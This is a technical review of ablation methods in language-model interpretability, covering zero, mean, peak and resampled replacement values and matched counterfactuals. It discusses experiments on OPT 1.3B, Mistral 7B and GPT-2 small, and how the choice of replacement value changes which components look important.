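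Engineers who speed up language models have used a similar idea. Zeroing small activations to save computation works poorly if most activations cluster away from zero. Chua, Pan and Jain (2024), in *Post-Training Statistical Calibration for Higher Activation Sparsity*, therefore subtract the mode η from a layer's inputs X and store its contribution in the bias:

Y = (X − η)W + (ηW + b)

Setting a small X − η to zero has the same effect as replacing the input X with η. The method uses one η for all the inputs to a layer and estimates it with the median or with a smoothed density curve, which avoids choosing bin edges.

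Chua and colleagues tested mode-centring on MLP neurons in two models that use the GELU activation function, whose outputs often peak slightly away from zero. When they allowed a 1% relative drop in accuracy on a set of question-answering tasks, centring raised the share of these activations they could zero from 30.5% to 50.3% in Falcon-7B and from 12.7% to 57.4% in MPT-7B. They did not centre the MLP activations of models such as Mistral 7B, because these already peaked near zero. *RoShift* (2026) instead subtracts a separate median for each MLP neuron, and reports that the medians vary little between calibration samples.

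As with zeroing small activations, the success of these methods is only weak evidence about full ablation, because they keep the distant values that peak ablation overwrites. Ablating only the attention neurons whose peak and mean are far from zero and from each other would be a more direct test. Pochinkov and colleagues chose neurons at random, so most of these probably had nearly the same replacement value under all three methods. They list a closer study of the atypical neurons as future work.

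## Resampling ablation: using values from another input

Resampling ablation sets a neuron to the value it takes on some other input, the donor. The replacement value varies with the donor, unlike the constants in zero, mean and peak ablation. The method comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Researchers now use the name for several procedures that remove quite different information.

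### The case for real activations

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of how a network performs a task. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and a researcher believes that part A checks whether the first exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and part D computes whether either check succeeded. If so, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. Another part, C, plays no role in the explanation, so it should be possible to replace its activation with one from any other input. Causal scrubbing makes many such swaps at once and tests whether the network performs as well as before.

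Resampling ablation replaces a component's activations with those it produces on other, randomly chosen inputs. Redwood Research defends the method by arguing that a component doesn't matter if later layers don't depend on which of its activations goes with which input, even though they may need those activations to have their usual distribution. A stricter definition, that later layers ignore the component entirely, would imply that researchers could insert enormous numbers without harm, but in practice that would wreck the model. Resampling tests the weaker claim directly, since over many draws the component keeps its usual distribution and loses only its connection to the current text.

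The neuron described earlier, whose value is near 1 or −1, might only distinguish British from American spelling. If the next word doesn't depend on the spelling, resampling would do no damage. Zero and mean ablation would still make the neuron look important, because later layers work poorly with values between −1 and 1.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, call resampling probably the most principled choice for a similar reason. Real activations are more likely to preserve unusual features of a network, such as extreme values. But this advantage depends on lining up the positions. If a model has massive activations at the first full stop, a donor whose full stop comes three words later won't supply them in the right place.

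If a neuron carries relevant information, resampling deletes that information and also spoofs it, by substituting a value that reflects a different input. Resampling is therefore a strict test of whether a component matters, but it can greatly overstate how much it matters.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found resampling too strict for their purposes. They trained small models on Python code with most weights fixed at zero, and looked for circuits that could do simple tasks with everything else ablated. In early experiments, the circuits did much worse with resampled values than with means, so the researchers used means. They concede that a mean can put the model in an unnatural state. But this matters only if the circuit depends on the ablated parts, and they expect the unnatural state to lower the circuit's score far more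 often than raise it.

*Through the Looking Glass* also kept a circuit and replaced everything else. The model's original prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. The higher figure may not be more accurate, because zeroing also deletes components that suppress the predicted token, while resampling replaces them with their values from a different text.

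### One donor or many

Each resampled value is one the model produces on some input, but the model may never produce the resulting combination of values. Suppose many neurons indicate that a text is in French, and a researcher replaces the value of one of them with its value from an English text. The new value conflicts with all the others, and the later layers may never have received such a mixture in training. Li and Janson count this as a form of spoofing, and Grant and colleagues' proof about swapping single coordinates shows how easily it happens.

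A researcher who ablates several neurons can take all the replacement values from one donor or use a separate donor for each neuron. Suppose the 64 neurons of a head all write in the same direction w, and all have the value 1 after a singular subject and −1 after a plural one. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, an ablated head with one donor adds 64w or −64w with equal probability, just as the intact head does. With 64 separate donors, most of the signs cancel, and the head adds a multiple of w that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 8.

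Using one donor therefore keeps the ablated neurons consistent with one another, but half the time they strongly indicate the wrong number. Using separate donors rarely gives a strong signal either way. In this example, the result is close to mean ablation with some noise added, but the head never produces such an output naturally. Redwood Research uses the same random donor for all the unimportant parts that feed into a given step, though the replaced parts can still conflict with the parts left intact.

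*Conditional Co-Ablation* allows a rough comparison between resampled values and random noise. In GPT-2 small, it replaced a head's neurons either with their values at one random position of one random prompt or with Gaussian noise that matched only each neuron's mean and standard deviation. It ranked heads by the resulting damage to find those that take over when others fail. The two rankings were about equally good, scoring 0.69 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping a head's neurons consistent with one another made no visible difference, though this result covers only one narrow task.

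### Different donors for one sentence

The choice of donor text usually matters more. The neuron from the discussion of mean ablation has a value of 3 when the answer is the first of the two names in the sentence, 1 when it is the second, and 0 on all other text. Its value is therefore 1 on the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary".

| Donor text | Answer in the donor | Inserted value |
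|---|---|---|
| "Add the flour and stir until" | Not a name | 0 |
| "Tom and Lisa went to the park. Lisa gave a book to" | Tom, the first name | 3 |
| "John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to" | John, the first name | 3 |
| "Mary and John went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to" | John, the second name | 1 |
| "x7 qp# vv 0k" | None | Unpredictable |

The first donor is an unrelated text from a general dataset, and the second is a random prompt from the same template. The first removes the signal that a name comes next, as the general mean does, while the second preserves it, as the task mean does. Donors from the template insert a value of 3 or 1, depending on which prompt is drawn.

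The third and fourth donors are matched counterfactuals, copies of the original that differ in a chosen respect. The third changes who gives the milk, so the neuron indicates John instead of Mary. The fourth also reverses the order of the names, so the answer changes from Mary to John but is still the second name. The inserted value therefore equals the original, and the ablation does nothing. A researcher who used only this donor would conclude that the neuron is irrelevant to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list donors for the same sentence in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and note that the fourth can reveal where the model represents the recipient's identity, but not where it represents the recipient's position.

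The last kind of donor input is nonsense text. The model does produce the inserted value, but on text unlike almost anything in its training data, so the fact that the value is a real activation is a much weaker reason to use it. Pochinkov and colleagues tried random characters, random tokens and generated text as donors.

Papers use the term "resample ablation" for different procedures. Li and Janson use it for replacing a value with an independent draw from the same set of texts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses it for replacing a value with the one from a counterfactual input. Heimersheim and Nanda treat it as another name for activation patching, the general practice of copying activations from one run of a model into another.

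### Why a counterfactual removes only part of the information

Resampling values from an unrelated input is a total ablation. Li and Janson classify counterfactual replacement, which takes values from an edited copy of the current text, as a partial ablation.

Resampling from the third donor in the table may not delete any information. If the researcher always switches only the giver, the neuron goes from 1 to 3 whenever the answer is the second name, and from 3 to 1 whenever it is the first. The inserted value still identifies the right answer, but the code is reversed. All the damage comes from later layers using the value as if the code were unchanged.

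Replacing the names with random new ones avoids the reversal but preserves the rest of the sentence. Li and Janson used donors of this kind in GPT-2 small. At the median component, the best constant did 89% as much damage as these counterfactuals but at most a third as much as the other methods. The counterfactuals probably did so little damage because they left some of the information in place and because the inserted values, which came from a sentence with mostly the same words, rarely conflicted with the others. Li and Janson think that good counterfactuals, where researchers can construct them, may measure deletion better than any other method that predates theirs.

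Matched pairs are fairly easy to construct for prompts built from a template. The two versions have to line up token by token, so Mueller and colleagues made sure every name in their version of this task was a single token in all the models they tested. The method also extends to less uniform tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* uses matched pairs for 46 tasks, including arithmetic, where "86 + 15" might become "86 + 16", and social reasoning, where a colleague who takes credit for someone's work might become one who helps with a flat tyre.

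Each of these pairs concerns one answer, but on ordinary text a language model makes a prediction at every position, and each prediction depends on different properties of the text. For example, it is unclear what a matched counterfactual for "The weather had been cold for weeks and the" should change. A researcher measuring the loss on 100,000 tokens would have to decide this for every token, which isn't necessary when the replacement values are constants or come from unrelated inputs.

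Resampling from a counterfactual prompt can also miss part of a mechanism. In one task that Gao and colleagues studied, the model has to continue a line of code with ".add" if a variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them can't affect the part of the circuit that copies the name to the end of the prompt, even though the model needs that part. Gao and colleagues found it easier to get good scores with matched prompts than with means, but the resulting circuits were less complete.

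### Averaging activations and averaging effects

Mean ablation averages the activations and runs the model once with the result, whereas resampling runs the model with many different activations and averages the effects. If R is a random donor's value and L(a) is the loss with the neuron held at a, mean ablation gives L(E[R]) and resampling gives E[L(R)]. McGrath and colleagues stress that these quantities are quite different.

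Suppose a neuron has a value of 1 after a singular subject and −1 after a plural one, and the two are equally common. In this example, the subject is singular and the next word is either "is" or "are". The model gives "is" a probability of 0.9 when the neuron is at 1, 0.5 when it is at 0, and 0.1 when it is at −1. The "lead" below is the score of "is" minus the score of "are" before softmax.

| Neuron's value | Lead of "is" | Loss in nats |
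|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 2.20 | 0.11 |
| 0 (mean ablation) | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 or −1 (resampling, average effect) | 0 | 1.20 |

Half of the donors leave the prediction unchanged, and the other half reverse it. The two ablations reduce the lead by the same amount on average, because in this example the lead is proportional to the neuron's value. However, resampling increases the loss almost twice as much, because of the effect of variance described earlier.

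McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced each layer's output at the last token with its output on each of 15 other prompts, and measured the change in the score of the model's top prediction. The effect varied substantially depending on which prompt supplied the replacement. They conclude that resampling requires a reasonably large sample but don't specify a size.

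The standard error of an average over n independent draws is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of a single draw's effect. With 15 draws it is about a quarter of s, and halving it would take 60 draws. Scoring each prompt separately therefore requires many donors per prompt. For an average loss over thousands of texts, one fresh donor per text may be enough, because averaging over texts also averages over donors. But if every text uses the same donor, the replacement is a fixed list of constants, and the result depends on a single draw.

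### Heimersheim and Nanda's advice, and later work

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend activation patching over zero or mean ablation in most situations, mainly because it lets researchers choose which information to change. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a donor prompt about the Louvre can show where the model handles the landmark, and an Italian translation can show where it handles the language. Zeroing a component that matters for either would worsen the prediction without showing which one the component handles. Heimersheim and Nanda advise small changes to the prompt when looking for a mechanism, and a wide range of changes when checking that a proposed circuit is complete.

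They also distinguish two directions of patching. Copying activations from an altered prompt into the original run, as in resampling ablation, tests whether the answer depends on the original activations. Copying the original activations into the altered run tests whether they are enough to restore the answer. If a later component works only when components A and B are both intact, overwriting either one in the original run breaks it, but restoring only one in the altered run does not bring the answer back.

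This advice is for researchers who want to locate a specific behaviour. It offers less guidance on measuring how much a neuron contributes to predicting text in general, since Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results don't extend beyond the prompts tested.

Later researchers have accepted the advice only in part. Mueller and colleagues use counterfactuals in their benchmark and fix the donor for every prompt so that all methods are given the same test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Heimersheim and Nanda when it warns that the choice between zero, mean and resampled values can change which circuit a researcher finds. Gao and colleagues found incomplete circuits, which is direct evidence against relying on narrow pairs alone, although Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to vary everything when checking a circuit would address much of that problem.

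Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Beyond Patching*, 2026) object that matched prompts take a lot of work to design and make the resulting circuit depend on the designer's choices. They instead rank components by the gradients shared across paraphrases of a prompt, which requires no donors. On twelve tasks in two small models, this did about as well as patching-based methods, or better. They still used activations from altered prompts to score the results, so their approach needs donors to test a circuit but not to find one.

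## Removing attention neurons step by step in OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B

The 2024 experiment by Pochinkov and colleagues is the most direct comparison of replacement values for attention neurons. They ablated randomly chosen neurons in OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B, increasing the share from none to all, using each of six replacement rules. Fixing half of Mistral 7B's attention neurons at their peak values lowered its top-1 accuracy from 60.05% to 51.30%. Replacing half of the neurons' values with their values on machine-generated text lowered it to 17.93%.

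### The design

Each step ablated another 10% of the model's attention neurons, chosen at random, or about 4,915 neurons in OPT 1.3B and 13,107 in Mistral 7B. Three runs used different random seeds, and so different selections of neurons. Every run measured accuracy and loss after each step on the same 100,000 tokens of the Pile. If those tokens were independent, the sampling error on an accuracy near 50% would be only about 0.16 percentage points, so the choice of neurons probably affects the results more than the choice of test text.

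Random selection spreads the ablated neurons roughly evenly across the heads. With half of the neurons ablated, an OPT head keeps 32 of its 64 on average, and with 90% ablated it keeps about 6. Even then, the chance that a given head has lost all 64 is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%, so only about one of the model's 768 heads should have none left. Nearly every head therefore still passes on some information about the text until late in the experiment.

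Three of the six rules set each neuron to a constant: its peak, its mean or zero. The other three resample the neuron's activation from a donor text, which is either random characters, random tokens from the vocabulary or text generated by OPT. The OPT text was also used for the other language models. None of the donors is ordinary text from the Pile. Pochinkov and colleagues note that other researchers usually resample within one task that already has a prompt template. They do not say whether each test text had its own donor text or all of them shared one.

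### Accuracy and loss

Pochinkov and colleagues plot every step as a curve and print exact figures for 50% and 90%. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Replacement | OPT, 50% ablated | OPT, 90% ablated | Mistral, 50% ablated | Mistral, 90% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0% ablated) | 55.05 | 55.05 | 60.05 | 60.05 |
| Peak | 44.54 ± 0.19 | 12.81 ± 0.29 | 51.30 ± 0.05 | 11.70 ± 0.26 |
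| Mean | 42.39 ± 1.84 | 12.59 ± 0.39 | 49.71 ± 0.70 | 10.84 ± 0.32 |
| Zero | 41.77 ± 2.76 | 11.05 ± 0.53 | 48.03 ± 0.50 | 9.53 ± 0.34 |
| Random characters | 25.97 ± 2.24 | 6.18 ± 0.43 | 27.01 ± 1.12 | 1.03 ± 0.12 |
| Random tokens | 27.51 ± 1.02 | 7.35 ± 0.46 | 26.10 ± 1.34 | 7.41 ± 0.25 |
| Generated text | 29.90 ± 1.65 | 5.55 ± 0.17 | 17.93 ± 0.33 | 4.11 ± 0.09 |

The losses, in nats, are:

| Replacement | OPT, 50% ablated | OPT, 90% ablated | Mistral, 50% ablated | Mistral, 90% ablated |
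|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0% ablated) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Peak | 2.93 ± 0.01 | 6.33 ± 0.04 | 2.35 ± 0.08 | 6.45 ± 0.03 |
| Mean | 3.09 ± 0.14 | 6.35 ± 0.06 | 2.43 ± 0.07 | 6.87 ± 0.12 |
| Zero | 3.19 ± 0.24 | 6.90 ± 0.10 | 2.49 ± 0.06 | 6.75 ± 0.04 |
| Random characters | 4.53 ± 0.20 | 8.40 ± 0.15 | 4.52 ± 0.16 | 12.71 ± 0.18 |
| Random tokens | 4.89 ± 0.13 | 7.80 ± 0.11 | 4.71 ± 0.15 | 7.25 ± 0.03 |
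| Generated text | 4.26 ± 0.16 | 8.67 ± 0.09 | 5.88 ± 0.10 | 10.80 ± 0.08 |

Perplexity makes the sizes easier to compare. A rise of x nats multiplies it by eˣ. Peak ablation of half of Mistral's neurons adds 0.46 nats, so it multiplies perplexity by e^0.46, or about 1.6. The other multiples are:

| Replacement | OPT, 50% ablated | OPT, 90% ablated | Mistral, 50% ablated | Mistral, 90% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
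| Peak | 2.0 | 60 | 1.6 | 96 |
| Mean | 2.3 | 61 | 1.7 | 145 |
| Zero | 2.6 | 106 | 1.8 | 129 |
| Random characters | 9.9 | 473 | 14 | 50,000 |
| Random tokens | 14 | 260 | 17 | 213 |
| Generated text | 7.5 | 620 | 54 | 7,400 |

Later ablation steps do more damage than earlier ones. Under peak ablation, removing the first half of Mistral's attention neurons raises the loss by 0.46 nats, and removing the next 40% raises it by another 4.10, so the average 10% step does about eleven times as much damage after the halfway point. In OPT the ratio is about six. This could be because the surviving neurons had been compensating for the ablated ones, or because each step moves the residual stream further from its usual states. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

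### Half of the neurons: mostly spoofing under resampling

Pochinkov and colleagues seem to have used each seed to select the same neurons under every rule. If so, the three constant methods delete the same information and differ only in spoofing. Under any of the six rules, deletion can cause no more damage than the total measured under peak ablation, the least harmful rule. Any additional damage under another rule comes from its replacement value.

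With half of the attention neurons ablated, this means that at least 0.14 of the 0.60 nats that Mistral loses under zero ablation, or 23%, are due to spoofing. In OPT the share is at least 27%. The shares are much larger for resampling, between 66% (OPT with generated text) and 88% (Mistral with generated text). Using the 3.99 nats that Mistral loses when half of its attention neurons are resampled from generated text to measure the value of the information in them would therefore overstate that value at least eightfold.

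Some excess from resampling is expected even with good donors. In the earlier parabola example with equal curvature on every text, resampling did exactly twice as much damage as the mean. Here it did between 2.4 and 3.1 times as much in OPT, and between 4.9 and 7.4 times as much in Mistral. The parabola may simply be a poor guide when half of the neurons change at once. But strange donors would also push the ratio above two. If a neuron has mean μ and variance σ² on ordinary text, and mean μ′ and variance σ′² on donor text, the expected squared change is

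σ² + σ′² + (μ − μ′)²

If the donors come from the same distribution as the test text, this comes to 2σ². A donor text that shifts the neuron's mean or spreads its values more widely makes it larger. These figures therefore probably exaggerate the effect of resampling from ordinary Pile text, and I would not use them to judge the version of resampling that most researchers recommend.

However, more natural donors did not reliably do less damage. Text generated by a language model resembles the Pile far more than random characters do. It was the least damaging donor on both measures in OPT at 50%, but by far the most damaging in Mistral. Pochinkov and colleagues do not explain why. Coherent text may give later layers a strong, consistent signal about the wrong topic, while gibberish gives them a weak one, but then generated text should have been more damaging in OPT too.

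They also write that random tokens cause the least degradation of the three. Their table supports this only at 90%, where random tokens degrade both models the least on both measures. At 50%, random tokens are never the least harmful, and they increase OPT's loss the most.

### Ninety per cent: worse than guessing

A uniform guess over Mistral's vocabulary has a loss of 10.37 nats. With 90% of its neurons resampled, Mistral does worse than that with two of the three donors, reaching 12.71 nats with random characters and 10.80 with generated text. At a loss of 12.71, the correct token gets a probability of about one in 331,000 (as a geometric average), about a tenth of what a uniform guess would give it.

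Lost information alone doesn't explain this result, so the resampled values must be making Mistral confident in the wrong tokens. OPT stays below its own uniform loss of 10.83 nats under all six rules, though 8.67 is still a poor loss.

The constant methods do better, at 6.33 to 6.90 nats, and for them token frequencies are a more useful yardstick. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, report an entropy for the Pile of 2.89 bits per byte when only the frequency of each token is known, and 2.04 bits per byte for bigram statistics. Multiplying by ln 2 turns these into 2.00 and 1.41 nats per byte. To get the loss per token, one then has to multiply by the average number of bytes in a token, which depends on the vocabulary:

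| Average token length | Loss from token frequencies | Loss from bigram statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bytes | 6.0 nats | 4.2 nats |
| 3.5 bytes | 7.0 nats | 4.9 nats |
| 4 bytes | 8.0 nats | 5.7 nats |

The conversion is rough because Belrose and colleagues counted tokens for a different model family, Pythia, and entropy per byte changes somewhat with the vocabulary. It is still accurate enough for a few comparisons.

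With half of the attention neurons held constant, both models have losses between 2.35 and 3.19 nats, far below every loss in the table, so they clearly still use context from well before the current token. With half of the neurons resampled, the losses are between 4.26 and 5.88 nats, about what bigram statistics would give, even though the other half are untouched.

At 90% removal, the constant methods give a loss close to that of predicting from token frequencies. They all do better than token frequencies if a token averages 3.5 bytes or more, and none does if it averages 3 bytes. They do worse than bigram statistics at every token length in the table, and a token would have to average about 4.5 bytes for them to match. This is surprising at first, because bigram prediction needs no attention.

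Spoofing is one possible explanation for the shortfall. The MLP layers may also have learned to rely on information that attention had already added to the residual stream, so they never had to produce bigram predictions by themselves. In that case, even the best possible constants would fall short of the bigram figure. An experiment with optimal constants at 90% would help to show how much each explanation contributes.

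### Does the peak beat the mean and zero?

Peak ablation ranks first among the constant methods in all eight comparisons (two models, two shares, two measures). But the margins are small, and Pochinkov and colleagues do not define the ± in their table. If it is the standard deviation, then with only three seeds a gap between two methods must be roughly two and a half times the larger ± to be statistically significant at the 5% level in a conventional test.

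By that rule, peak ablation beats zero ablation in five of the eight comparisons: Mistral's accuracy at 50%, and both measures for both models at 90%. It beats mean ablation in only two, both for Mistral at 90%. None of OPT's gaps at 50% passes. Peak ablation leads mean ablation there by 2.15 points of accuracy, but the accuracy under mean ablation has a ± of 1.84. If the ± is a standard error instead, a gap would have to be even larger to pass.

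If each seed ablates the same neurons under every rule, a better test is to subtract the results seed by seed, which removes the variation caused by the random choice of neurons. The differences might then be very consistent. Peak ablation's wins in all eight comparisons hint at this, but they are not independent, because accuracy and loss come from the same runs. Pochinkov and colleagues report only the averages and the ± values, which are not enough to run this test.

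In OPT at 50%, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds is 0.19 under peak ablation, 1.84 under mean ablation and 2.76 under zero ablation. If the same neurons are ablated under all three methods, the information lost with them apparently varies little from seed to seed, and the larger spread under zero ablation comes from the replacement value. A few neurons far from zero could produce this pattern, because zeroing would do much more harm with seeds that included them. This is only a guess, since a standard deviation from three numbers is very noisy and Mistral's losses show no such pattern.

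The paper's results section ranks mean ablation second and zero ablation third, but its discussion calls zero ablation the close second for these models. In the table, mean ablation does better than zero ablation in seven of eight comparisons. The exception is Mistral's loss at 90%, which is 6.75 nats with zero ablation and 6.87 with mean ablation, a gap no larger than the ±0.12 reported for the mean. Accuracy in the same runs is higher with mean ablation (10.84% against 9.53%), so mean ablation seems to leave Mistral right more often but more confident when it is wrong.

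Constant replacement values clearly preserve accuracy better than resampling. With 50% of attention neurons removed, the best resampling result is 12 percentage points below the worst constant in OPT and 21 points below it in Mistral.

Results for the other two models are less consistent. In RoBERTa Large, the masked model, removing 50% of the neurons lowers accuracy from 73.04% to 52.55% with the peak, 51.10% with the mean and 48.69% with zero, the same order as before. At 90% the order reverses, with zero at 11.20%, the mean at 10.46% and the peak at 6.37%. Resampling from random tokens gives the lowest loss at 90% (11.32 nats, compared with 12.99 for zero), perhaps because RoBERTa is trained to repair texts in which some tokens are random. Pochinkov and colleagues say that random tokens also give the best accuracy, but zero and the mean both do better at 90%. In the vision transformer,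 which sorts images into 1,000 classes, removing 50% lowers accuracy from 80.32% to about 48% under all three constants, with no significant difference between them, and to 39.29% with values from random pixels. At 90%, accuracy is at most 0.5% under every method, close to chance. The peak's advantage therefore applies to the two causal language models, and perhaps to RoBERTa when a moderate share of neurons is removed.

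### What limits the experiment

None of the six rules uses the constant that minimizes loss. Li and Janson found a large advantage for such constants when ablating single components of GPT-2 small, but nobody knows whether it also holds when ablating half of the neurons in a 7-billion-parameter model. If it did, most of the 0.46 nats that peak ablation adds to Mistral's loss would also come from spoofing, and the ranking of peak, mean and zero would only compare three fairly poor constants.

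The neurons are selected at random, so the curves describe an average neuron and give little information about any single one. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) instead removed neurons according to how much more they mattered for one capability than for the model's general performance. They found that both attention and MLP neurons were specialised by task, which an average over random neurons does not show.

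Pochinkov and colleagues also don't say which texts are in the dataset D that their formulas refer to, or whether they measured the means and peaks in the intact model or updated them as the ablation went on. Suppose a neuron in layer 20 averages 0.4 in the intact model, but would average only 0.1 once half of the neurons in the first 19 layers are held constant. Setting it to the intact model's mean of 0.4 would then shift it by 0.3 on average, even though the mean was used to avoid such a shift.

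The experiment may have used *taker*, a PyPI package for editing language models, though the paper doesn't mention using it. The package's example code loads a model from the same account name that hosts the experiment's code. *Taker* has a mask that sets chosen neurons to zero, and a separate function that replaces the zero with a fixed offset for each neuron. That design would suit values collected once, in advance, but the package could equally be given new offsets after every step.

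Stale values would hurt mean and peak ablation more as the ablated share grows, but would not affect zero ablation. This might be why zero ablation overtakes mean ablation on Mistral's loss at 90%. But peak values would go stale in the same way, and peak ablation still clearly beats zero ablation there.

OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B are old, and far smaller and weaker than the leading models of 2026. Zeroing massive activations ruins some models and leaves others unaffected, so there is no strong reason to expect the size of the gaps between replacement values to carry over to another model.

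### Evidence from newer models

No later work appears to have repeated the full design, which removes a growing share of randomly chosen attention neurons and compares several replacement values. The closest experiments differ in at least one of these ways, usually by removing whole heads or layers.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method. It replaces heads' activations with their means immediately before the output projection, so it ablates attention neurons in groups, and it measures the rise in loss on 10,000 web documents in models with up to 3 billion parameters. It ranks the heads by function, such as how strongly they continue repeated patterns, and ablates at most 20% of them. It also reports the rise in loss by position in the text. Pochinkov and colleagues report one average over all positions, which could hide a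 difference between early tokens, where there is little context to lose, and late ones.

Removing whole attention heads seems to do much more damage than removing the same share of neurons at random. In *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) zeroed up to half of the heads in several models, starting with those scored as least important. With half the heads removed, Mistral 7B had a perplexity on Wikipedia text of 54 using the best scoring method they tried, which relies on gradients, and between 553 and 1,072 using three others. Other researchers have measured about 5 for the intact model. Even the best method therefore multiplied perplexity by about ten, whereas zeroing a random half of the neurons multiplied it by 1.8 on the Pile. In LLaMA-3-8B, a newer model, perplexity was 48 with the best method and about 20,000 with the worst.

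The two multiples were measured on different texts, so they are not strictly comparable, but the texts alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Zeroing a head removes its whole contribution, while zeroing random neurons leaves nearly every head with part of its output.

Dewage and colleagues used the gradient score to choose which heads to remove from Mistral. Perplexity was 93.6 with an eighth of the heads removed and 13.3 with a quarter removed, so removing more heads repaired most of the damage. This could happen if the later step removed a second offset that had been pushing the residual stream in the same direction as the first removal, whereas losing more information can't explain the improvement. An experiment that records only a few steps can miss such reversals. The study used a single seed, so it doesn't show how common they are.

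Removing entire attention layers at random is even worse. *GatePrune* (2025) removed between 1 and 25 attention layers from LLaMA-13B, whose initial perplexity on Wikipedia text is about 5.1. When the layers were selected using its own score or a data-driven one, perplexity rose sharply only after more than 16 were removed. With random selection, it rose to the hundreds or thousands.

A few units can account for much of that kind of damage. Mudarisov and colleagues traced an extreme outlier in their head-removal experiments to one head in the first layer of Gemma-7B. With random selection, the result depends heavily on whether the draw includes such a unit, and three seeds are a small sample. This is less of a problem when removing random neurons than random heads, because a draw of half the neurons includes about half of those in every head.

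Removing a few random heads does very little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroed five random heads out of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. Scores fell by 0.2% on a broad knowledge test and did not fall on arithmetic. The largest drop, 6% on a set of school mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of about the same size. Zeroing the five heads that mattered most for those problems lowered the score by 40.6%, and setting them to their means lowered it by 36.3%. Zeroing also lowered scores more than the mean did in OPT and Mistral at 50%, but in both cases the gap is within the noise.

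The replacement value seems to matter more as the ablated share grows. For Mistral, the losses under the three constants differ by up to 0.14 nats at 50% and 0.42 at 90%. *Through the Looking Glass* found a similar pattern with other units and other replacement values. When it replaced only the components it had identified as responsible for a prediction, its measure of how necessary they were ranged from 74% to 81% across zeros, means and resampled values. In the reverse test described earlier, which replaces everything else, the share of predictions preserved ranged from 3% to 33%. Zeros preserved 33% and means only 5%, whereas in OPT and Mistral the two give similar results up to 90% ablation.

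## How the replacement value changes which components look important

Researchers often use ablation to decide which parts of a model to study. They ablate each head or neuron in turn, rank them by how much damage this causes, and start with the highest-ranked ones. Changing the replacement value can change the order of this ranking, and therefore which components researchers choose to study. If the change only doubled every measurement, the order would stay the same.

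### Importance as a loss gap

Li and Janson measure a component's importance by the ablation loss gap:

Δ = loss of the ablated model − loss of the intact model

The loss here is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, so the intact model's own loss is zero. Next-token loss can give the same component a different importance. Suppose removing a component changes the model's predictions but makes them neither better nor worse on average. The component's importance is then zero when measured by next-token loss but positive when measured by KL divergence.

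How much worse the predictions get when a component is ablated also depends on what replaces its activation. Using zero measures the effect of switching the component off. Using the mean measures the effect of stopping it from varying, and using a resampled value measures the effect of making it respond to a different input. Using the constant that minimises the loss comes closest to measuring how much the component's information helps prediction.

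These questions can produce different rankings. Take three neurons, and suppose that moving any of them by some amount raises the loss by half the square of that amount. The last three columns give the loss gaps in nats:

| Neuron | Mean | Standard deviation | Zeroed | Set to its mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 2.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.640 |
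| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.250 |

Neuron A is the most important of the three under zero ablation and the least important under the other two methods, because it adds a large constant to the residual stream but almost no information. An engineer who wants to delete A without storing a bias needs the zero-ablation figure of 2.005, but a researcher who used it to study what the model computes from the text would waste time on A.

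A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In this example, Spearman's rank correlation, the usual version, is −0.5 between zero and mean ablation. It is 1 between mean ablation and resampling, because resampling doubles every gap, which leaves their order unchanged.

### A comparison on GPT-2 small

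Li and Janson ranked all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small under six replacement values. They ablated a head by replacing all 64 of its attention neurons together. The model again had to name the recipient in a sentence, and the matched counterfactuals were the same prompts with random new names.

| Replacement value | Average gap in nats | Best constant's gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactuals |
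|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Best constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

At the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as replacing the component with the best constant. Mean ablation did about three times as much, and resampling did between five and six times as much. All of the damage beyond that of the best constant is spoofing, so spoofing makes up about 89% of the typical damage under zero ablation and about 67% under mean ablation.

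The correlations in the last column show that spoofing changes the ranking of components, at least for zero ablation, so it does not multiply every gap by the same factor. Li and Janson compare each method with counterfactuals because they consider these the best earlier way to isolate the effect of deletion.

A correlation of 0.590 still allows many mistakes about which components rank highest. As a rough estimate, if the two sets of gaps, suitably rescaled, follow a joint normal distribution, a researcher who picked the top 16 of the 156 components under zero ablation would find only about 6 of the 16 that rank highest under counterfactual ablation. The researcher would find about 10 with mean ablation or resampling, and about 11 with the best constants.

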